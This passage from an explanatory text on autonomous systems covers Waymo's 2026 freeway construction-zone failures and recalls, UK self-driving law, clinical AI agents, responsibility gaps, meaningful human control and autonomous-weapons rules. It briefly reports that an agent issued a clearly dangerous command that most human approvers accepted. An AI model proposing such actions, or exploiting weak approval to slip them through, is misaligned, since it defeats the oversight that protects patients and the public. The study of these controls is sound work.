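| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | A person who must take over when the system requests it |
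| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain | The system, which reaches a minimal risk condition without help |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | The system |

Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. As with the levels of agent autonomy described earlier, a higher level does not mean a system performs better. A level 2 car with an attentive driver may be safer than a badly designed level 4 car.

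### Responsibility under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* turns these engineering ideas into legal duties. A government minister may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver fails this test, even if the driver rarely has to act. The authorisation must list the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, which gives its operational design domain legal force.

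The Act then divides responsibility among three roles:

| Role | Who it is | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | Making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test |
| User in charge | A person in the vehicle who can take over, if its design requires one | Taking over when the vehicle demands it |
| Licensed operator | A company that runs vehicles without a user in charge | Detecting and responding to problems during journeys |

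The self-driving entity must be competent, reputable and financially sound. It is listed on a public register, so a victim or police officer would not have to work out which of several suppliers to approach first.

The user in charge has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the user has not committed the offence. A defendant who relies on this immunity must prove that certain conditions were met. The user still has duties unrelated to the driving, such as having insurance.

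A vehicle may also issue a "transition demand", an instruction for the user to take control by a deadline. The user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare, and the vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also cope safely if the user never responds, perhaps because they have fallen asleep.

The minister can suspend or restrict an authorisation even if no one has been injured. A traffic infraction by the vehicle is enough, and the minister can act on a suspicion while officials investigate.

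Most of this is not yet in force:

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| General provisions | In force since 20 May 2024 |
| Extension of tampering offences to self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Most of the permit rules for automated taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing terms such as "self-driving" | Due to start on 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, self-driving entities and operator licences | Not in force as of June 2026 |
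| Immunity for the user in charge | No practical effect until the minister can authorise vehicles |

The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027. Britain already has a pilot scheme for passenger services, and the separate 2018 law that makes insurers pay victims first is in force. No court has yet tested the new division of responsibility.

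### Waymo's construction-zone failures

A freeway lane can be within a car's domain at 9 p.m. and outside it an hour later because a road crew has put out cones. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to respond correctly to such closures in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix ignores signs closing a ramp |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into active work lanes |
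| 12–16 June | Waymo recalls 3,871 driving systems and begins a software update |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo issues another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a coned-off section of US Route 101 |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
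| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Waymo had counted at least 13 cases of its robotaxis entering construction zones by the June recall, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBT News, citing the recall papers, reports that some cars entered because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards, and others because they did not recognise the construction zone. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, warned in its recall notice that a car could enter a closed zone and keep driving.

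A minimal risk condition offers little protection in either case, because a car that does not recognise a closure has nothing to trigger a stop. The domain therefore protects people only if the system can detect when it is leaving that domain.

Waymo's updates did not stop its cars from driving into road closures. The June update was meant to make cars detect and avoid construction zones, and Waymo had paused freeway rides before resuming them later in the year. The November update was meant only to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars drove into another closure three days later.

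California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the workers in the closed lanes and the failure of earlier corrective measures (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

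Waymo then paused freeway rides across the United States, although California's order applied only within the state. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company said it was working with officials to resume the rides and called the events "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept when three cars entered the same closure. City-street rides continued, as did freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

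The first of the two November recalls concerned closed lanes and covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it had no permanent fix at the end of the month, so Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways. The second recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

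Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. Without the number of freeway miles, we cannot calculate a rate, so we do not know whether Waymo's vehicles enter closures more often than human drivers do. California still had a good reason to act, because the vehicles entered closed lanes again after two updates, which was direct evidence that the updates had not solved the problem.

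Driverless cars have had trouble with flooded roads and school buses as well as construction zones. In April, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow a car and then drive it into the water, and restricted where the cars could operate until it had a remedy. NHTSA is also investigating cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo had installed an update meant to prevent this. Narrowing the operating domain is therefore a sensible first response to a fault, since it takes effect before anyone has found a reliable repair.

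### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

In its own analysis, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The comparison works like this:

1. Waymo counts its crashes in which somebody reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault. The data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA.
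2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways.
3. It raises that rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The resulting rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers:

reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

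Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, 841 fewer than the 1,023 expected from human drivers. The adjustment in step 3 accounts for only part of the reduction. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

Waymo chose the method and has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the data and used methods from peer-reviewed papers, so other researchers can check the calculation. The results of a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favour Waymo. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

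This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. The reduction varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The evidence does not cover the freeway driving that California restricted, because the human comparison excludes freeways. It also combines several versions of Waymo's software. There are too few miles to estimate fatal crashes separately.

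Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The British safety principles must aim for a higher standard, that of "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo acknowledges that a crash rate for unimpaired drivers would be useful, but nobody knows exactly how many miles those drivers drive.

### Roads and clinics compared

A clinical agent's record is much harder to summarise:

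| Question | Driverless car | Clinical agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit of work? | A mile | A blood result, a message or a dose change, each with different risks |
| What counts as a bad outcome? | Mainly a crash | A wrong treatment, a missed test, a delay or false reassurance |
| When does harm appear? | Usually at once | Sometimes months later |
| Who records it? | Police, insurers and a federal regulator | Perhaps nobody, if the patient does not connect the harm with the agent |
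| What is the human comparison? | Crash records for the same area | Often no reliable record of how many similar errors clinicians make |
| Is stopping safe? | Often, if the car can reach a suitable place | It depends on the patient, who may go without treatment |

Miles differ too, so Waymo adjusts for location, but crashes on different streets are still similar enough to count together. An agent's errors can be much less alike. If an agent sends 10,000 correct reminders and one wrong dose, its error rate is very low, but that rate is little evidence of whether it should change doses.

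Clinics have the advantage of time. A car that reaches a limit at speed may have only seconds to respond, while an agent handling a mildly abnormal potassium result can often wait an hour for a nurse. But the nurse may be busy with another patient, whereas the user in charge is already in the car.

### Vehicle rules that clinics can use now

A clinic can define an operational design domain for each of its agent's tasks. For the potassium agent, it might include these conditions:

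- The patient is an adult outpatient who is not on dialysis.
- The laboratory has not reported a problem with the sample.
- The record contains a recent kidney result.
- The results tool has passed that morning's test with a fictional patient.
- A nurse is available to take over.

If any condition fails, the case should go to a person. Ordinary software can check most of this list without relying on the model, but the records it checks may be out of date. A patient who started dialysis at another hospital last week may still look like an ordinary outpatient in the clinic's record. The agent would then carry on normally, like a Waymo car that does not recognise a closed lane.

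The Waymo events are also a reason to test each repair in the conditions that caused the original failure. After an update to the results tool, the clinic should run tests on past cases with old, missing and conflicting values before restoring the agent's access. It should restore access one task at a time, just as Waymo could continue city rides while its freeway service was suspended.

The British rule on transition demands suits clinical work well. An agent's request for help should reach somebody who can act on it, give that person enough time to act, and come with a plan in case nobody responds. The potassium clinic already hands over to its duty nurse in this way, but Doctronic's system does not work this way when it cannot read a pill bottle.

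A medical regulator could also adopt the idea of a self-driving entity by requiring one named organisation, usually the developer, to be responsible for each agent's continuing safety. The hospital would resemble the licensed operator, with a duty to notice and respond to problems in daily use. A hospital that rewrote the agent's safeguards might have to take on both roles.

Regulators should be able to restrict an agent after a serious near miss, as California did with Waymo. To do this, they would have to hear about near misses. Police, passengers and bystanders can see a car drive through cones, but a needless blood test looks much like a necessary one. Hospitals would therefore need to report certain events even if no patient was harmed, such as an order for the wrong patient that a nurse cancelled in time.

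### Rules that would need new evidence

Waymo's safety figures cannot justify less supervision of a clinical agent. A developer would need a similar body of evidence for each kind of task. Suppose clinicians seriously harm one patient in 10,000 potassium follow-ups. To show with about 95% confidence that an agent does better, its developer would need roughly 30,000 follow-ups without serious harm. A clinic that handles 40 follow-ups a day would take three years to reach that number. Fifty such clinics could do it in three working weeks if they used the same version of the agent and reported harm in the same way.

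As with Utah's renewals, the count would mean little unless somebody followed the patients' health afterwards. The developer would also have to repeat at least part of the work after a major update. Evidence from repeat tests would not show that dose changes are safe, just as Waymo's figures for city streets do not show that its cars are safe on freeways.

The minimal risk condition needs to be tested separately. Engineers can test whether a car reaches the shoulder and stops. For an agent, a hospital would have to compare what happens to patients when the agent stops, hands over or continues with fewer functions. The best choice may differ between two patients with the same test result, for example if only one has a heart condition, so counting successful shutdowns would not show whether stopping was best for each patient.

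Immunity for the supervising clinician would be the hardest driverless-vehicle rule to apply to clinical care. The user in charge is protected because the government has first found that the car can drive safely without anyone monitoring it. A physician who approves every dose change is closer to the driver of a level 2 car, who remains responsible for supervising it. Immunity might be fairer for routine tests that an agent orders alone, if the physician does not control the agent's design and patients can still obtain compensation.

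Utah's promise not to discipline named prescribers gives physicians some of this protection. But the state made that promise before the pilot had produced any results, whereas the British Act requires a safety assessment first. A medical regulator following the British sequence would have to decide how safe an unsupervised agent must be for each task before releasing physicians from responsibility for its decisions.

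## The debate over machine autonomy and responsibility gaps

If a regulator releases physicians from responsibility for an agent's decisions, someone else has to take it on. Some philosophers argue that nobody may be suitable. They call this a responsibility gap, a situation in which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a harm, although it seems that someone should be. Most of them write about weapons, but their arguments apply to any agent that acts without approval.

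### Three meanings of autonomy

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which people use for three different things:

| Meaning | What it involves | Does the potassium agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Working out the steps of a task without detailed instructions | Yes, it chooses its own tool calls |
| Authority | Permission to act without a person's approval | For repeat tests, but not for dose changes |
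| Moral agency | Understanding moral reasons well enough to deserve praise or blame | Probably not |

Arguments about autonomy go wrong when they switch between meanings of the word. A developer might argue that an agent can handle a whole task, so nobody needs to approve its work. But being able to work independently doesn't give the agent authority to do so, because that is the clinic's decision. A company might argue that nobody approved a harmful message, so the agent is to blame. This argument shifts from authority to moral agency, and California's AB 316 now bars a similar one in court. It is also a mistake to treat an agent as safe because it is "only a tool", since an agent without moral agency can still send a prescription to a pharmacy.

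The confusion could affect the law. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that some legal scholars want liability to depend on a system's degree of autonomy. Such a rule would have to specify which meaning of autonomy it used, because an agent can be highly independent but have authority only to draft.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

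1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for anything that departs from the manual.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
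4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it is too fast or has information they lack.
5. Some harms are therefore outside everyone's control, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can harm healthy people. The program is meant for use where no senior pathologist is available, so there is none to check each result.

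The third premise fits today's agents only loosely. An agent built on a fixed model does not learn from each patient in Matthias's sense, though its output varies and any notes it keeps can change what it does later. Matthias rightly notes in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will, and dismisses statistical knowledge for that reason. But physicians prescribe drugs with known rates of side effects and answer for the decision, although they cannot tell which patient will be harmed.

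Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has made no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

| Candidate | Reason to blame them | Sparrow's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers | They designed the weapon | They may have warned of its limits, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged |
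| The commander | Sending the weapon meant accepting a risk, as with artillery shells that may miss | If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander does not control the choice |
| The machine | It made the choice | It cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it |

He adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this to our enemies as a sign that their lives matter, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If nobody can be held responsible for the deaths the weapon causes, it is wrong to use it.

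Sparrow accepts that a missile that merely steers itself raises no new problem, and he doubts that machines will become moral agents. He is concerned with machines whose autonomy falls between these two cases, and he compares them to child soldiers. Children make real choices in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison suggests a reply to Sparrow, because the adults who send children to fight are to blame for sending them.

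### Testing the replies on an unforeseeable error

Suppose a hospital's version of the potassium agent also reads specialists' letters to judge how soon each patient needs a repeat test. One patient has a potassium of 5.7 and needs a same-day test because of a heart condition mentioned only in a letter. The agent has handled thousands of similar letters correctly, but an odd combination of phrases in this one leads it to book the test for the following week, and the patient collapses before then. The developer and the hospital had tested the agent thoroughly, its supervisors had enough time, and there had been no earlier sign of the fault.

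On Matthias's argument, this is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disagrees, because he thinks people can control a risk without controlling the particular harm. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that:

- if they give it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if they do not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

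A commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol does not control whether it bombs a particular group of soldiers, since it might have acted differently, but does control whether anyone is put at risk of being bombed. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible for the death despite having no control over which victim dies.

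Good intentions may remove the blame, but not this responsibility. In another of his examples, a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. In the hospital case, the executive who deployed the agent would have to do the same. Although nobody could have predicted the effect of those phrases, it was predictable that the agent would sometimes misjudge a letter.

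This is a persuasive answer to who should explain the harm to the patient, but it applies only to people who had a real choice about using the system. If the hospital told Dr Osei to work with the agent, the argument does not justify making her the moral crumple zone. It also establishes less than Sparrow asks for, since he wants someone to put on trial for a war crime and Himmelreich mostly identifies someone who must give an explanation. Himmelreich also does not say how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk a person took, and without some limit an executive would have to answer for almost anything.

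Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A hospital director could do this before an agent is used in patient care. If the agent harmed a patient, the family would know whom to approach, and the director would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before signing. But signing would not make the director blameworthy for an error that no amount of care would have prevented.

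Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a special gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument in two cases. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then the demand to blame someone is mistaken, so there is still no gap. In the hospital example, the second case means that the family's anger is understandable but has no proper target, as when a patient dies from a drug reaction that nobody could have predicted.

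One might object that a nurse who misread the letter would have been responsible. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap includes a comparison of this kind. Königs (2022) points out in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that the answer depends on which human action we imagine. A nurse who skimmed the letter would be to blame. The fairer comparison is with a nurse who read it carefully but was misled by a very strange passage, and that nurse might not be to blame.

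Königs accepts that gaps may exist but argues that people who believe in them have not specified when they occur. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce its risks and it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. The hospital case meets this condition, but only because it is defined as one in which everyone was careful. In real cases, an investigator has to find out whether anyone was at fault, and a careless hospital or developer has a strong incentive to claim that the error was unforeseeable.

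Königs also doubts that gaps would do much harm if they did occur. The worry that they would encourage dangerous behaviour seems weak if gaps arise only when everyone has taken proper care, because careless people would still be blameworthy. He also rejects the worry that gaps would make a war unjust. In the hospital case, the patient could still have a moral claim to compensation, which Königs treats separately from blame.

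Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, so it makes no sense to accept that one exists and be untroubled by it. This is mostly a point about words, since calling the hospital case a "blameless accident" instead would leave the patient no better or worse off. Danaher goes further than Königs and thinks some gaps are welcome. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

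It seems right that nobody deserves blame for the unforeseeable error, that the hospital owes the patient an explanation, and that the patient should not have to prove carelessness to receive compensation. But most of the potassium clinic's earlier errors, such as the faulty update to its results tool, were foreseeable. Calling them responsibility gaps would let people escape blame they deserved.

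### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, often without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition with two necessary conditions.

**Tracking** means the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts changed in a way that should change the decision, the system's behaviour would change too. For example, a program seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave correct answers for the wrong reason, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

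**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

Having a person in the loop is not enough to meet either condition, because that person may lack the information or time to do more than press a button. Control also does not require someone to approve every action. A commander who understands a weapon and restricts it to suitable conditions may have more control than an operator who approves each strike without understanding the weapon.

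Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. The potassium clinic would be in the same position if its IT lead knew about a change to the results tool but regarded patient safety as Dr Osei's job, and nobody told her about the change.

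The clinic's main safeguards contribute to the two conditions in different ways:

| Safeguard | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Keep the agent away from decisions it handles badly, but do not make it respond to the right facts | Help if the people who set them understand what the agent can still do |
| Approval | Helps if the reviewer sees the relevant facts and has time to refuse | Helps if the reviewer also knows the system's weaknesses and accepts responsibility |
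| Logs | Do not affect the action they record | Can identify who was involved, but not whether that person understood the system |

Narrow permissions are useful for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under human control if it has separate lanes and never meets any. Similarly, a potassium agent that cannot change doses never has to weigh the reasons for and against a change. It can still order an unnecessary test, so the clinic has to decide how reliable the agent must be at the tasks it is still allowed to do.

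Approval often fails in practice. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment, for instance, accepted a clearly dangerous command. Logs only record what the agent has already done, so they can't satisfy tracing, which requires someone who can prevent a bad outcome as well as someone to blame for it. They are still worth keeping, because a person who studies past failures will understand the agent better. The clinic probably comes closest to meeting both conditions if it combines all three safeguards with training for one named person, who is told about every change to the system and can suspend it.

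An action can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon, and a clinic manager who deliberately sets an agent to delay expensive tests has meaningful control of the agent.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments broadly agree that people should keep some control over weapons, but not on how much:

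| Source | What it would allow | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023 | Autonomous weapons, including ones that select and attack targets without further human action | Design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, position of 2021 | Some autonomous weapons, but not unpredictable ones or ones that target people | Limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, and be able to supervise and switch off the weapon |
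| United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Not settled | Not settled |

The American directive requires testing, training and, for many weapons, review by senior officials, who in effect decide what level of human judgement is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve each target. This flexibility makes sense for a system that has only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, but outsiders can't easily check whether the standard has been met. The Red Cross would set firmer limits on where and how a weapon operates. These limits resemble narrow permissions, and it is easier to verify that a weapon stayed within them than that a commander exercised good judgement.

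The UN talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The expert group's task was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, so countries rely on the existing laws of war and their own policies. A new treaty would bind only the countries that accepted it.

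Sparrow predicted that human approval would not last. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. Once one country removes the operator, others have a strong incentive to follow. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees similar pressure in American competition with China, where military planners increasingly treat speed as necessary for survival. He thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own judgement. That danger exists whether or not machines can be moral agents, and a rule about "appropriate" judgement offers little protection unless someone checks how commanders decide.

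### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Another disagreement is over who may set a system's limits. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

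The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

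There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a developer limit how a government uses its model. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and an army cannot easily depend on a supplier that might restrict a system during a war. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies are normally free to decline work they consider dangerous. The developer's case is strongest when the limit rests on evidence about the model's reliability, and weaker when it rests on a view about which lawful policies a government should pursue. A ban on autonomous weapons could rest on both.

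Hospitals have a partial solution to the same problem. A developer can state what its agent is not safe to do, a hospital can impose stricter limits, and regulators can overrule both. For military AI, a legislature could act as the regulator and decide which uses need human approval, so that this would not depend on the terms of one contract. If the customer removes a developer's limit, tracing requires someone on the customer's side to understand the model well enough to take over responsibility for that use.

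### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. By "fully autonomous" they mean agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

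Their conclusion is convincing for agents without firm limits, because nobody can list in advance what such an agent might do, test it properly, or say what it would take to repair the damage. But the link between autonomy and risk rests on a general argument rather than on measurements. Giving an agent more authority can reduce risk if the human alternative is slow or often wrong. Their definition concerns how far an agent can go beyond its limits, so it does not cover a system that acts without approval but can do only a few things.

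Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that pilots defer by default to aircraft collision avoidance systems in split-second emergencies, although they can override them. Automated insulin pumps deliver insulin without approval for each dose, up to a set limit. In both cases, a person could not approve every action in time, and the range of responses is narrow enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

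*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* makes a broader case for machine autonomy in medicine. It argues that the more an AI system outperforms clinicians, the stronger the moral reason to work with it or defer to it, even if nobody can fully explain its decisions. Refusing to use the system to avoid a responsibility gap would mean accepting harm it could have prevented.

Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting for a physician leads to 20 deaths in every 10,000 urgent cases, while an agent that acts at once leads to 12, including any caused by its own mistakes. Requiring approval would then lead to eight more deaths per 10,000 cases, and wanting someone to blame would be a poor reason to accept them. A hospital would need real figures for each task. It should also compare the agent with other options, such as hiring a second night physician or letting the agent take only the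 safest emergency step while it calls for help. If one of those led to only ten deaths, the agent's advantage over waiting for a physician would not justify giving it full authority.

### How weapons and medicine differ

An autonomous weapon can harm people when it works as intended, so its designers have to ask whom it may lawfully harm as well as how often it makes mistakes. A clinical agent has no legitimate reason to harm anyone, so improving its accuracy addresses more of the objections to it than improving a weapon's accuracy would. Some critics, including the Holy See, think it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it is.

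Unlike the targets of a weapon, patients can also be asked for consent. A hospital can tell them that an agent will handle part of their care and offer them a clinician instead, as Utah's renewal pilot does, although this choice means little if the clinician has a three-month waiting list. Hospitals do not face an enemy who gains an advantage when they wait for human approval. The pressure to remove that approval comes mainly from costs, staff shortages and delays, and a health system can decide to pay for more reviewers.

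Medicine also has stronger means of holding people to account. An injured patient may be able to get the records, sue for compensation or complain to a licensing board. A family whose relative dies in an air strike often cannot find out which system selected the target, and may have no court that will hear a claim against a foreign army. Accountability in war therefore depends more on the threat of prosecution for war crimes, which is a reason to take Sparrow's worry about blame more seriously there than in a clinic. But his point about relatives applies in both. The family of the patient with the heart condition should be able to meet someone from the hospital who knows why it trusted the agent to read that letter.
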